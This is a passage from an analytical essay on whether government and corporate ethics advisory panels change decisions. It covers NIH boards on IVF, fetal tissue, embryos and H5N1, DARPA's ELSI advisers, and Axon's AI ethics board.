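Some commenters had warned about this in 2018. They wanted the committee's duties to stay in the guidelines, where they thought the duties would be safer than in a charter. NIH answered that charters were the usual place for them. The commenters had a point. NIH took eight months and a round of public comment to remove the old committee's duties from the guidelines, whereas NExTRAC's members learned by email in May 2025 that the director, Jay Bhattacharya, was closing the committee.

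NExTRAC produced four reports in about six years. The first, in 2020, was on how to choose its topics, and later ones covered health data and public involvement in clinical research. The report on gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, came closest to the old committee's work. NIH asked under what conditions, "if any", it could support releasing organisms carrying gene drives, so the committee was at least free to answer that there were none.

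NExTRAC's revival in September 2025, three months after its termination, did not last. At that month's meeting, which was to be the members' last, Bhattacharya praised their report on public involvement, according to the opening of a STAT article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Abrams quotes him as telling them that the closure "does not represent a diminished commitment by me to seek advice". In its notice, NIH had scheduled two hours for the members to discuss and possibly finish the report. NIH probably revived the committee just for this.

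In August 2026 the NIH website still listed 14 members and a charter that runs until September 2027. The charter allows for 0.8 of a staff position, down from 1.5 in 2023. The newest report, on public involvement, is dated November 2025.

The original committee's guidelines may soon be replaced as well. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed in August 2026 to replace them with a broader policy on biohazards, and took comments until October 19. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), compliance would still be a condition of funding. Local biosafety committees, which currently must approve every gene transfer trial, would have to approve only those with particular risks, such as a product that can multiply or that patients can shed. Institutions would also have to post their accident reports on a public website.

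## When officials overrule a panel or choose it to say no: NIH boards on embryos, fetal tissue and viruses

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee could hold up a gene therapy trial because NIH kept appointing members and its directors generally accepted their votes. Other boards at NIH and its parent department had strong legal powers or voted almost unanimously, but officials could still get the result they wanted, sometimes by leaving the seats empty.

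### An approval rule with nobody to approve

From the mid-1970s, federal rules required an ethics advisory board to review and approve each application for federal money to study in vitro fertilization (IVF), which means fertilizing an egg outside the body. Joseph Califano, then secretary of health, education and welfare (HEW), set up the Ethics Advisory Board in 1978, the year of the first IVF birth. Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979) reported that the 13 members included doctors, scientists and ethicists, and that Califano wanted them to hold hearings around the country. In May 1979 the board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) found such research ethically acceptable, on conditions that included a 14-day limit on studying embryos in the laboratory.

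The board closed in 1980 without approving a single application, according to the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights. The rule requiring the board's approval stayed in force, so NIH could not fund the research, and nobody in government had to announce or defend a ban.

The National Academies' *Fetal Research and Applications* (1994) says the government dismantled most of its ethics review during the 1980s, in a political climate influenced by opposition to abortion. That climate explains why the Reagan and Bush administrations never revived the board, but not why it closed, which happened before Reagan took office. Congress removed the requirement in the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993, the same law that protected the ELSI set-aside. BioWorld reported that grant applications started arriving that summer.

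The board's advice had no effect, because NIH funded none of the research that the board had found acceptable. Officials kept federal money out of the whole field for 13 years by leaving the board empty. IVF research meanwhile continued with private money, without the review that the rules were meant to provide. When a law requires a board's approval but doesn't say what happens if there is no board, whoever appoints the members can block the research by appointing none.

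### The 1988 panel on fetal tissue transplants

In 1987 NIH scientists asked to transplant tissue from aborted fetuses into patients with Parkinson's disease. James Wyngaarden, NIH's director, had the authority to approve the study but referred it to the health department because he expected controversy. In March 1988 Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health, suspended federal funding for such transplants and told NIH to get outside advice on ten questions, most of them about abortion. Other research with fetal tissue continued. NIH had supported 116 grants and contracts for such research in 1987.

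James Childress, an ethicist and one of the panel's 21 members, describes what followed in *Deliberations of the Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel*. NIH chose Arlin Adams, a retired Republican judge who opposed abortion in most circumstances, as chair. It also appointed three other opponents of abortion after vigorous lobbying over the nominations. Defenders of the research worried about these appointments, while its critics thought the panel as a whole leaned toward supporting it.

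The panel heard more than 50 invited speakers. Eighteen members supported the report's opening answer, which was that the tissue's origin in abortions was "of moral relevance" but that using it was "acceptable public policy". The panel's safeguards would prevent anyone from raising donation with a woman before she had decided to have an abortion, unless she asked. She could not choose who received the tissue, and nobody could pay her for it. In December 1988 the committee that advises NIH's director accepted the report unanimously and recommended lifting the moratorium.

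Louis Sullivan, the next health secretary, extended the moratorium indefinitely in November 1989. He argued that the chance to help a patient would sway some undecided women toward abortion. He also doubted that clinics could keep the decision to donate separate from the decision to have an abortion, since they might have to ask about donation before the operation. The panel had considered both points and found no evidence that 30 years of donating fetal tissue for research had led to more abortions. But neither side knew much about how women decide whether to have an abortion, so the dispute was partly over who had the burden of proof.

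Sullivan also used the panel's words against it. He cited the 18 votes for the statement on moral relevance but did not mention that the three members who voted against it opposed the research. Some panel members later wished they had called the transplants "ethically acceptable" instead of softening the wording to win more votes.

Patricia King, a law professor on the panel, thought the trouble began with Windom's questions. In a commentary on Childress's account, she suggested that the panel would have written a more coherent and perhaps more persuasive report if Windom had simply asked when, if ever, the government should support such transplants. But a better report probably would not have persuaded Sullivan. The White House had leaked a draft order banning the research before the panel first met, and Sullivan's views on abortion had been an issue at his confirmation hearings.

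The panel therefore changed nothing in 1989. Asking for its advice even helped the administration, which could keep a temporary moratorium for 19 months before it had to defend a lasting one.

Congress tried to lift the moratorium in 1992. Only 148 House members and 12 senators opposed the bill, according to the Human Life Review, an anti-abortion journal. But President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, and the House could not override him. Bill Clinton lifted the moratorium in January 1993. He supported abortion rights, so he would probably have lifted it without a panel.

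The panel's influence is easier to see in the 1993 NIH law, which included safeguards much like those the panel had proposed. For example, the law forbids paying for the tissue or letting a donor choose the recipient. This changed conduct, but it came more than four years after the panel's advice and required a new president.

### The 1994 panel on embryo research

After Congress removed the IVF rule, NIH could fund embryo research but had no guidelines for it. It appointed the Human Embryo Research Panel, whose 19 members came from science, ethics, law and other fields. The panel divided possible research into acceptable, unacceptable and in need of further review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Embryo Research*. It approved studying embryos left over from fertility treatment if the donors consented. More controversially, it accepted creating embryos for some research.

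According to Hoke's *New Funds Possible for Embryo Research*, Representative Robert Dornan and about 30 other members of Congress sent NIH's director a letter of opposition on September 19, 1994, eight days before the date of the panel's report.

On December 2 the NIH director's advisory committee accepted the report by 9 votes to 0. The president overruled part of it the same day. Clinton (1994), in *Statement on Federal Funding of Research on Human Embryos*, thanked the committees but refused federal funding for creating embryos for research, without explaining why he disagreed. He also announced plans for a new national bioethics commission.

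Clinton's order still allowed research on leftover embryos. The new Republican Congress soon stopped that too with the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a condition on the health department's 1996 budget barring federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996* describes the amendment as a response to ethical concerns about federally funded embryo research. Congress has kept the ban ever since.

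The panel failed to get either kind of research funded, and it may have made things worse for researchers. *Stem Cell Research Funding*, a history in The New Atlantis that is critical of embryo research, notes that the panel received many hostile public comments. If the panel had recommended research only on leftover embryos, its opponents would have found the report easier to accept. But the election is a strong rival explanation for the ban, because the new majority might well have passed it whatever the panel recommended.

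The Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, blames the advisers. One of its writers, who testified before several of these bodies for the US Catholic bishops, argues that the advisers' moral premises conflicted with those of the administrations they advised, which made their recommendations "both controversial and unhelpful". This explanation fits the 1988 panel better than the 1994 one, because Clinton did not reject most of the 1994 panel's advice. It is also unclear what a secretary would learn from advisers chosen because they agree with him.

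### The 2020 board on fetal tissue

The 1993 law had also limited what a health secretary could do alone. According to NIH's *Report of the Human Fetal Tissue Research Ethics Advisory Board* (2020), the secretary may withhold money from a project on ethical grounds only if a majority of an ethics board recommends doing so, or if the board supports the project and the secretary finds that advice "arbitrary and capricious".

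But the secretary appoints the board. The law requires at least one lawyer, one ethicist, one practicing physician and one theologian, and between a third and half of the members must be scientists. A secretary can meet these quotas with people who already oppose the research.

In June 2019 the first Trump administration stopped NIH's own scientists from using tissue from elective abortions and announced an ethics review for outside projects. Alex Azar, the health secretary, then appointed 15 people to the review board, including the research director of the Charlotte Lozier Institute, the education director of the National Catholic Bioethics Center and several university scientists. The names became public on the morning of July 31, 2020, the day of the board's only meeting, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *NIH Holds Meeting Human Fetal Tissue Research Ethics Advisory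 Board*.

The board discussed 14 proposals, all of which had passed scientific peer review, and advised Azar to withhold money from 13. Two of the 13 votes were unanimous, ten were by at least two to one, and one was 8 to 7. The board voted 9 to 6 against withholding money from the remaining proposal, which used stored tissue to develop a model that could make fetal tissue unnecessary in later research.

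Two members wrote in a dissent that a "large majority" of the board had publicly opposed all fetal tissue research and that the department had clearly set the board up to block as many projects as possible. The AAMC reported that nearly 70 organizations wrote to Azar accusing the board of serving a "pre-determined objective". Supporters told the National Catholic Register that an ethical review was long overdue (*Pro-Lifers Hail HHS Ethics Board’s Findings Against Fetal Tissue Research*).

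The voting record only partly supports the dissenters. All 15 members, including the dissenters, voted against two of the proposals. One lacked consent documents for some of its tissue, and the other did not say how much tissue it needed. A board with different members might also have objected to these two.

The board's members could vote only on whether to withhold the money, not to request revisions. Yet a revision could have fixed many of their objections, such as a short literature review or a missing sentence in a consent form. Some members said they would support certain projects if the fetal tissue were removed. But researchers had included it in those projects because NIH required them to compare new laboratory models with existing ones. The dissenters predicted that blocking these comparisons would keep fetal tissue in use for longer.

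The board mattered in that Azar could not lawfully have withheld the money on ethical grounds without one. But the administration had already turned against the research and Azar chose every member, so there is little reason to think the board's advice changed his mind. It mainly gave legal force and some respectability to a change the administration already wanted.

### Fetal tissue policy after the board

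The board's influence ended with the administration that appointed it. In 2021 the health department reversed the restrictions and announced that it would not convene another such board, according to AAMC's *Restrictions NIH Funded Fetal Tissue Research Reversed*. Applicants still had to justify their use of fetal tissue.

In January 2026 NIH went further than Azar and stopped funding any research that uses tissue from elective abortions. NIH (2026) gave mainly scientific reasons, including better alternatives and a decline in such research to 77 projects in fiscal year 2024. Its announcement mentions no ethics board. The ISSCR, the main international society for stem cell research, objected that NIH had not consulted scientists first. UCSF's *NIH Fetal Tissue Change of Policy* explains that researchers may still use tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths, and may redirect funds from current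 projects to work the policy allows.

The next day the department extended the ban to all its agencies, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said "the ethics demand it", according to HHS. His appeal to ethics could matter in court because the 1993 law restricts a secretary's power to withhold money from projects on ethical grounds without a board. NIH also paused additions to its list of approved embryonic stem cell lines, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026). In October the Defense Department adopted a similar ban on fetal tissue, Ertelt reported in *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (2026), an article for an anti-abortion news site.

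| Date | Change in fetal tissue policy | President's party | Most recent panel advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1988 | Moratorium on transplant research | Republican | None |
| November 1989 | Moratorium extended indefinitely | Republican | Lift it |
| January 1993 | Moratorium lifted | Democratic | Lift it |
| June 2019 | NIH scientists barred from using the tissue; new ethics review for others | Republican | None on these projects |
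| 2021 | Restrictions reversed | Democratic | Withhold money from 13 of 14 projects |
| January 2026 | NIH funding ended | Republican | The same |

Republican administrations imposed all the restrictions in the table, and Democratic ones removed them. The party in power predicts these decisions much better than the panels' advice does, which suggests that the advice had little effect on whether the government funded this research.

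### The biosecurity board and H5N1

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the government on dual-use research, which is legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause harm. Under HHS's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012), the board gives advice "as requested", so officials largely decide what it considers.

In late 2011 officials asked the board about two unpublished papers on whether H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread among mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In December the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised versions and hearing new information, it supported full publication of both papers, one unanimously and the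 other by 12 votes to 6. The journals then published both papers in full.

The board's first recommendation delayed the papers by several months and probably made the researchers explain the risks and benefits more carefully. But the experiments, which NIH had helped fund, were already finished, so the board could affect only who learned the details, and those eventually became public.

The reversal may have been an honest response to new information. But Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained afterward that officials had arranged the meeting to produce a vote for publication. He was one member on the losing side, but a sponsor can influence a vote by choosing whom the members hear from.

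The board's official NIH page, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, lists no meetings between November 2012 and October 2014. By July 2014 the government had let go 11 of the original members, including Osterholm, according to The Scientist's *Government Cracks Down on Biosecurity*. "I don't know why they do or don't do things," Osterholm said. The board had first met nine years earlier, so new appointments were reasonable, but the timing meant it lost much of its experience with H5N1 just before its next big assignment.

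In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for some research that could make flu and two other viruses more dangerous. The board had not met for almost two years when the pause was announced, so it can't be credited with the decision. More likely causes were accidents at federal laboratories that summer and the discovery of old smallpox samples on NIH's campus.

The board probably had more influence on what came next. Officials asked it how to evaluate such research, and in May 2016 it recommended an extra review, before funding, for the few studies most likely to produce a dangerous virus. Federal guidance in January 2017 called for such reviews, and the pause ended that December. The board helped design a review process that officials were already looking for, but it did not decide which projects passed.

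### A new virus policy with little role for the board

A 2024 policy combined the rules on dual-use research and dangerous viruses, an option officials had asked the board to consider. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced it in July 2026. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a microbe or toxin more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

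The policy does not mention the biosecurity board, which was barely functioning. A federal statute requires the board to exist, as Counsel Stack's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* shows, but in September 2026 its official page listed five voting members out of a possible 25 and no meeting since November 2024. The charter posted there dates from April 2024 and was due for renewal two years later. The board's last listed assignment was to study how AI models might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The new policy directs the White House science office to convene a group of federal agencies to follow that subject.

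The policy also calls for a separate body, with ethics experts among its members, to review projects that might fall under the ban before they can get federal money. Its only job is to make sure that a project does not meet the definition of banned research. The agencies that fund the research had until October 18, 2026 to set up the body. An earlier suspension of the research stays in force until the body exists and the agencies have issued their guidance. If they are slow, the lack of a review body will act as a ban, as the lack of an Ethics Advisory Board did for IVF.

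### Is a refusal a sign of good ethics?

Many scientists would object to counting blocked research as a success. The organizations that wrote to Azar thought the 2020 board was impeding potentially lifesaving research. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts warned that the virus ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If these critics are right, an influential panel can do a lot of harm, and a test that counts stopped projects as successes would count that harm as a success too.

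This is a good objection to treating influence as a virtue, but a change of direction measures only influence. An influential panel can be wrong, and supporters of fetal tissue transplants believe the 1988 panel was right and was ignored.

Whether a refusal was right depends partly on questions a vote cannot settle, such as the moral status of a fetus. People who disagree about those questions can still compare how the panels worked. The 1988 panel met in public, after an outcry over plans to close some meetings, and printed its opponents' dissents. The 2020 board published its votes and reasons for each proposal, which many panels do not do, but it discussed the proposals in private and gave the researchers no chance to revise them.

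Opponents of abortion could answer that a fair hearing means little if most of the panel starts from a mistaken premise. That is a reason to leave the final decision to officials who answer to voters, as long as they defend it themselves. Sullivan gave his reasons in a 1989 letter. Representative Ted Weiss could then ask for the evidence that transplants would lead to more abortions, and he said the department had produced none.

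## Attaching advisers to a single program: DARPA's ELSI panels

The NIH boards left a record of votes and reports, so outsiders could see when officials overruled them. DARPA's ethics advisers usually serve one program and talk mostly to the official who runs it. They can speak up while plans are still easy to change, but few people outside the agency learn whether the plans changed.

DARPA starts roughly 50 short programs a year, each run by a manager with wide discretion. Managers come for two years, which the agency can extend to four. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and the agency's first ELSI visiting scholar, calls the turnover "a feature, not a bug" in the podcast interview *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024). A former manager says in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that candidates pitch a program at their job interview,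 but nine times out of ten they end up running a modified version or something else. Managers pick the small team of government employees who help choose among proposals. The contractors then work in phases, and those that miss their technical targets may not reach the next one.

This makes ethics advice easy to use because an adviser has to persuade only one person. That person can add a requirement until DARPA signs the contracts, and has another chance at the end of each phase.

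Attaching advisers to a single program also makes their advice easy to ignore. The program manager has often promoted the idea from the start, does not need the advisers' approval, and will probably have left before anyone uses the technology. In *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, considered letting managers forecast the risks of their own programs, but warned that they may face pressure to play down the risks of "the projects they champion".

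### From a canceled program to a set of recommendations

DARPA's best-known ethical failure, Total Information Awareness, did not involve advisers. It was a program to search large amounts of data for signs of terrorism, and Congress cut off its funding in 2003 after a public outcry over privacy. Route Fifty's *DARPA sets privacy rules for its programs* (2010) reported that DARPA adopted privacy principles that year to counter such concerns and promised to respond openly to privacy assessments of its unclassified work. Also in 2010, DARPA asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a way to think through the ethics of military research.

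*Findings and Recommendations*, a chapter in the resulting 2014 National Academies report, advises agencies partly by appealing to their self-interest. It uses another DARPA project, the Policy Analysis Market, as a warning. The market was meant to forecast political events by letting people trade on them, as in a futures market. Critics objected that it could give someone a financial reason to commit terrorism, and the project ended before researchers had properly explored a method that the committee thought promising.

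The committee wanted agencies to screen every proposed project, including classified ones. Applicants would describe the ethical issues they foresaw, and agency staff would decide whether the project raised significant concerns that nobody had thoroughly explored. Most projects would not, and could go ahead. For the rest, reviewers would ask how likely and serious the problems were and whether anyone could reduce them. The agency could then drop, slow or change the project, or pay for research on its effects. Since first guesses are often wrong, staff would periodically recheck all projects, even those that had passed.

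On accountability, the committee recommended that senior leaders make a public commitment and name someone responsible for these issues across the agency. It borrowed a model from engineering companies, where a safety or quality specialist on a project reports both to the project's manager and to a head of safety or quality outside the project. If a DARPA program manager ignored an adviser, the adviser could then raise the concern with someone else. This would fix much of the weakness of advising a single manager, but the committee offered it only as one possibility. It also wanted the process to have a "light footprint" and thought screening would rarely require even one full-time employee.

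### Safe Genes, a program that was already about safety

DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) gives three programs as examples of how the agency uses ethics advice. The first, Safe Genes, looked for ways to control, block and reverse gene editing, including gene drives. DARPA planned to spend $65 million on it over four years, according to Harvard Medical School's *Safeguarding Genes*, and chose seven research teams in July 2017.

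Independent ELSI experts advised the program. One was a Harvard researcher whose National Academies biography lists the work among several experiments in governing new technology. According to a slide from the agency's biology office, the tasks of such advisers include analyzing issues like gene drives, attending meetings, helping with the media, and talking to staff when a new program begins or a problem comes up (DARPA, 2024). They could evidently join discussions early, but none of the listed tasks involves approving an experiment.

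Safety was the program's purpose from the beginning. Xconomy's *With New Program, DARPA To Encourage Safety “Brakes” For Gene Editing* reported that the program's manager, Renee Wegrzyn, compared the research to brakes that let a car go fast. She announced three lines of work: switching gene editors off and on, developing drugs to block them, and removing engineered genes from the environment. All three are still on the program's final web page, DARPA's *Safe Genes*, so there is no sign that the program changed direction.

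The advisers may have had more effect on how the research was conducted. DARPA required all the work to be done in biosecure facilities and had the teams talk to regulators so they could design experiments to address the regulators' questions. But DARPA does not credit the advisers with either requirement, and a program created out of fear of misuse would probably have required secure laboratories anyway.

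The clearest products were for people outside the program. DARPA lists a public introduction to gene drives, a classification of ways to involve communities in controlling disease-carrying insects, and two publications it labels "codes". These may have helped other researchers, but publishing a code doesn't ensure that anyone follows it.

### Drones that test how people react

The second example, Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), raised harder questions. A drone would approach an unknown person in a city, give a warning or an instruction, and observe the response. It might do this several times before sending a soldier the video, the location and a record of the person's reactions. The soldier would then decide what to do.

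URSA had a panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and other academics that met quarterly and gave written technical guidance, according to FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019). The ethicists first met before DARPA signed contracts with the four companies that would develop the technology. The program's manager, Lt. Col. Philip Root, said the early analysis had "proven to be absolutely essential" (Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019)). He said this only a few months after the companies won their contracts, and tests were not due until fiscal year 2021.

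Neither Root nor Paul Scharre, one of the advisers, told Defense One about a specific design change that came from the panel. Both stressed that a human should judge whether someone is a threat. Scharre was comfortable with machines that present facts but less so with machines that make judgments. Root planned to use autonomy while suspicion was low and bring in a person as it rose. The panel may have helped decide where to divide the work between machine and person, but "supervised" was already in the program's name when DARPA announced it. Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) shows that the program, as announced, also included the idea of provoking a reaction and measuring it.

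Root told FCW that people might react angrily to a drone in their face, that the program "might mean that we're terrorizing the population", and that it could make things worse. He also ranked ways to get a reaction by how much harm they could do, from a spoken message to warning shots. If the panel had any effect on URSA, it was probably on choices like these, and it would be visible in the quarterly guidance.

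### The comparison that DARPA gave up

Crootof provides the strongest evidence that advisers changed a DARPA design. Before she became the visiting scholar, she served on an ethics working group for a program she did not name. She later learned that DARPA had planned to test the group's value by having one track of the program use its suggestions while another did not.

The contractors wanted the advice and told DARPA that the suggestions were simply good engineering, so the agency stopped keeping the two tracks apart, which ended the test. The contractor that adopted the most suggestions was also the only one to meet every technical goal and go on to the next phase. According to Crootof, the program stayed on schedule.

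The program probably would not have made this design change alone, since Crootof says the contractors would not have had these ideas. The change is weaker evidence that the advice made the technology succeed, because a well-run team may be both readier to listen to outsiders and better at building things. The original comparison could have helped to separate the effect of the advice from that of the team, as some studies of ethicists working in laboratories have tried to do. Crootof was also a member of the group and was working for DARPA when she gave the interview.

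Programs can most easily accept advice that improves their product. A recommendation that would delay a program or make it give up its aim would be a harder test of a panel's influence, but her account does not include one.

### Delegating decisions about the wounded

DARPA's third example, In the Moment, is about decisions on which experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. The agency wants to know when people would let an algorithm make such decisions, and whether they would be more willing if it reflected the values of humans they trust. DARPA (2024) says the aim is AI that people could trust and "not be foolish to do so". The first case was triage, or deciding which wounded soldiers to treat first.

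DARPA funded ethics advice as part of this program. It chose a University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses to supply experts throughout the research (DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023)). The call for proposals, DARPA's *In the Moment*, gave this team better access than most ethics panels get. The team was to work with every other team, explain military policy to the developers, and lead a process for testing the ethical effects of design choices during software development. It also had to draft a model for certifying triage algorithms, to help decide when the military should adopt one.

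But DARPA had already settled the most contentious question by having the program study "human-off-the-loop" decisions, which the algorithm makes without a person. The call excluded any approach that needed a person to make the difficult decisions. DARPA also asked the ethics team to recommend changes in military policy that would make the best use of the technology. The team could therefore influence which values an algorithm expressed and how the military should test it, but objecting to delegating these decisions at all was outside its role.

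The program's proposed measure of success had a similar limit. Medical professionals would compare answers without knowing who or what had produced them. DARPA wanted them to prefer delegating to the value-matched algorithm over an ordinary one 60% of the time in the first phase and 80% in the second. Such a result would show which algorithm people preferred, but they might still be wrong to trust it. Contractors could propose another measure, but only DARPA could adopt it.

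The program later appeared to change in two ways. In June 2023 its manager, Matt Turek, said that the research might also support systems whose decisions a human could override. The contractors were only starting work then, so the ethics team is unlikely to be the reason. The larger change was to the second phase, which DARPA had planned to spend on triage after mass-casualty events. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by the contractor Kitware, describes a second phase on cybersecurity instead.

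The switch is the only change of direction visible in DARPA's three examples. It may have happened because the ethics team had doubts about letting software choose among dozens of wounded people. But money, technical results or a military customer's interest could explain it just as well, and the call had made the second phase depend on funding and technical progress.

### Advice for the whole agency

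In May 2023 DARPA began to look for an approach that would cover all of its programs. It gave experts four weeks to send in up to four pages on eight topics, including oversight, fair access and civilian uses of military technology (DARPA's *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI* (2023)). The first topic was broad frameworks for judging risk. The National Academies had delivered one at DARPA's request nine years earlier, and the fact that DARPA was asking again suggests that using it had not become routine.

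In its reply, the Institute for Progress proposed that DARPA put probabilities on risks such as theft or misuse by an adversary. It wanted most forecasts to cover periods short enough that the agency could check them while the forecasters were still in their jobs.

Crootof, who had been at DARPA for six months by July 2024, took a less numerical approach. She described an assessment that was becoming standard for every program still in planning. She or an outside expert first made sure they understood the problem and the proposed solutions. They then discussed with the program's staff what could come up during the research, such as rules on animal experiments, and what would follow if the technology worked, including who would benefit, who could be harmed and who might feel threatened. Finally, the adviser made recommendations, such as consulting the privacy staff, setting up a working group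 or changing the program's measure of success. For a useful medical device, for example, a low price could be one of the goals.

DARPA's director, Stefanie Tompkins, described the purpose more broadly in DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024). She thought the consequences of generative AI were still too uncertain to predict, and compared them with those of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. People at the time foresaw online games but not social media. She wanted programs to produce information that would give policymakers choices other than accepting a technology or banning it, which would mostly change decisions made outside the program.

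By 2024, then, DARPA was doing much of what the National Academies had recommended, at least on Crootof's and Tompkins's accounts.

| Recommendation in 2014 | Practice described in 2024 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders commit themselves publicly | The director promoted the effort at public events | Yes |
| Someone is accountable across the agency | A visiting scholar, normally for a year, who advises and designs the process | Partly |
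| Staff screen every project | An assessment of each program during planning | Largely, for whole programs |
| Staff recheck projects as they proceed | Conversations when somebody raises a problem; regular rechecking is a goal | Partly |
| Managers learn to spot ethical issues | Crootof tried to make the questions a habit for everyone | Partly |
| Outside experts advise | Consultants whom Crootof had trained advised particular programs | Yes |

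The accountability recommendation matters most here, and appointing a visitor who leaves after a year is a weak way to carry it out. The National Academies had also warned that agencies with high turnover forget how they handled earlier problems. Crootof said she would have failed if staff merely filled in her worksheet and considered the matter closed.

DARPA was interviewing candidates to replace her for 2025, and she hoped others would follow in 2026 and 2027. Safe Genes is complete, while In the Moment was still running in January 2026. ASIMOV, a program that develops ways to measure whether autonomous systems can follow human ethical norms, was also to have its own ELSI advisory group, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Launches Ethics Program for Autonomous Systems*.

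### Is private advice franker?

Almost everything known about these advisers comes from DARPA, its contractors or the advisers themselves, and minutes of their meetings are seldom public. Even unclassified advice can stay private if the advisers give it individually.

The most important stage of the advisers' work is secret. Crootof said she spent the vast majority of her time on programs that DARPA had not yet approved, and that she was not allowed to discuss them. She was also willing to consider whether a program should begin at all, by comparing its risks and benefits with those of work already under way elsewhere. That question was never in the remit of the genome project's ethics program. If her advice ever stopped a bad idea, it probably did so at this stage, when stopping a program would cost the least and outsiders would see no evidence of it.

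There is a good argument for keeping these conversations private. When Crootof asked managers about a risk, some explained what they were doing about it, and others admitted they had not thought of it and started taking notes. Managers who expected the exchange to be published might have defended their plans instead. Adversaries could also learn from early publicity what DARPA was working on. The National Academies add that outside advisers can be more honest than employees, who may feel pressure from their superiors, although outsiders may soften their criticism if they want the agency to hire them again.

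But a manager can still ignore frank advice, and a private adviser cannot appeal to the public. National security also does not explain all of the secrecy. DARPA expected the teams on In the Moment to do all of their work without controlled information, and it required the ethics team to submit written policy suggestions at the end of each phase. Publishing those suggestions should reveal few military secrets, and it could show whether the team had questioned mass-casualty triage before DARPA moved to cybersecurity.

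For other programs, DARPA could keep the discussions private and release the file a few years later. The file would need to include the dated assessment, the program plans from before and after the assessment, and the manager's reasons for rejecting any recommendation. It should also cover ideas that never became programs. Where the material is classified, reviewers with security clearances could read it and publish only how many plans changed and why. For the program in which DARPA gave up its comparison, the list of suggestions and each contractor's designs would be enough to check most of Crootof's account.

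## Advising a company that may ignore the advice: Axon's AI ethics board

Outsiders seldom learn what DARPA's advisers recommended, but they can compare the advice of Axon's AI ethics board with what the company did next. The board published its advice on face recognition and license plate readers, and the nine members who resigned in 2022 later wrote a report on the advice Axon had gone against.

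About 94% of US police agencies use Axon's Tasers, according to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023), the report by the board members who resigned. Axon is also the country's largest maker of body cameras.

### What Axon promised its advisers

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how Axon paid the board. By then the board had grown from eight members to 11, and each could receive $15,000 a year, made up of a $5,000 payment and $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some declined the meeting fees or gave them to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school that planned the meetings and drafted the reports. The center's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board. These payments gave members some reason to speak well of the arrangement, so their later criticism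 is better evidence than their early praise.

Axon showed the board unreleased products and answered detailed questions about them. In return, members signed limited nondisclosure agreements, which let them discuss a product only once Axon had made it public. The board wrote in 2019 that its advice seemed to have made Axon "shift directions" on what to develop. But the agreements could hide the board's biggest successes, because members could not describe a secret product that Axon had dropped.

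Axon also promised one or two public reports a year, according to Biometric Update's *Axon creates AI-focused ethics board*. The Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board* lists three, the last of them about 2020.

Axon's most important promise was to consult the board. Under its operating principles, the board would have a chance to discuss the pros and cons when Axon considered a technology with substantial ethical risks, and Axon would discuss any ethically troubling product with the board before launching it. The principles did not specify how much notice the board would get or what would happen if Axon broke its promise.

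Members said they joined mainly because Axon had promised them independence and information, and because they thought that influencing such a large supplier could affect how police use technology in general. Several civil rights advocates declined Axon's invitation, partly because of the nondisclosure agreements. In an open letter, 42 groups told the new board that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it gave a central role to people from the most heavily policed communities.

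### Face recognition and the six-year delay

The same letter called real-time face recognition on body cameras "categorically unethical to deploy". Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had said that the company was not developing the technology but had it "under active consideration", according to IAPP's *Advocates urge Axon to abandon facial recognition consideration*. NPR's *Body camera maker weighs adding facial recognition technology* (2018) explained that face recognition could help Axon sell software subscriptions, which it was turning to for revenue as cameras got cheaper. In May 2019, Smith was still talking about an "opportunity to do this", as Quartz's *Axon, the maker of police body cams, won't pursue facial recognition* reported.

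The board spent much of its first year on face recognition. It considered three fairly mild uses: identifying a driver who has forgotten her license, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. Each was more complicated than it looked. For example, a driver might not feel free to refuse a scan, and nobody knew how often drivers forgot their licenses. In June 2019 the board concluded that the technology was not reliable enough for body cameras and that it worked less well on women, young people and people of color.

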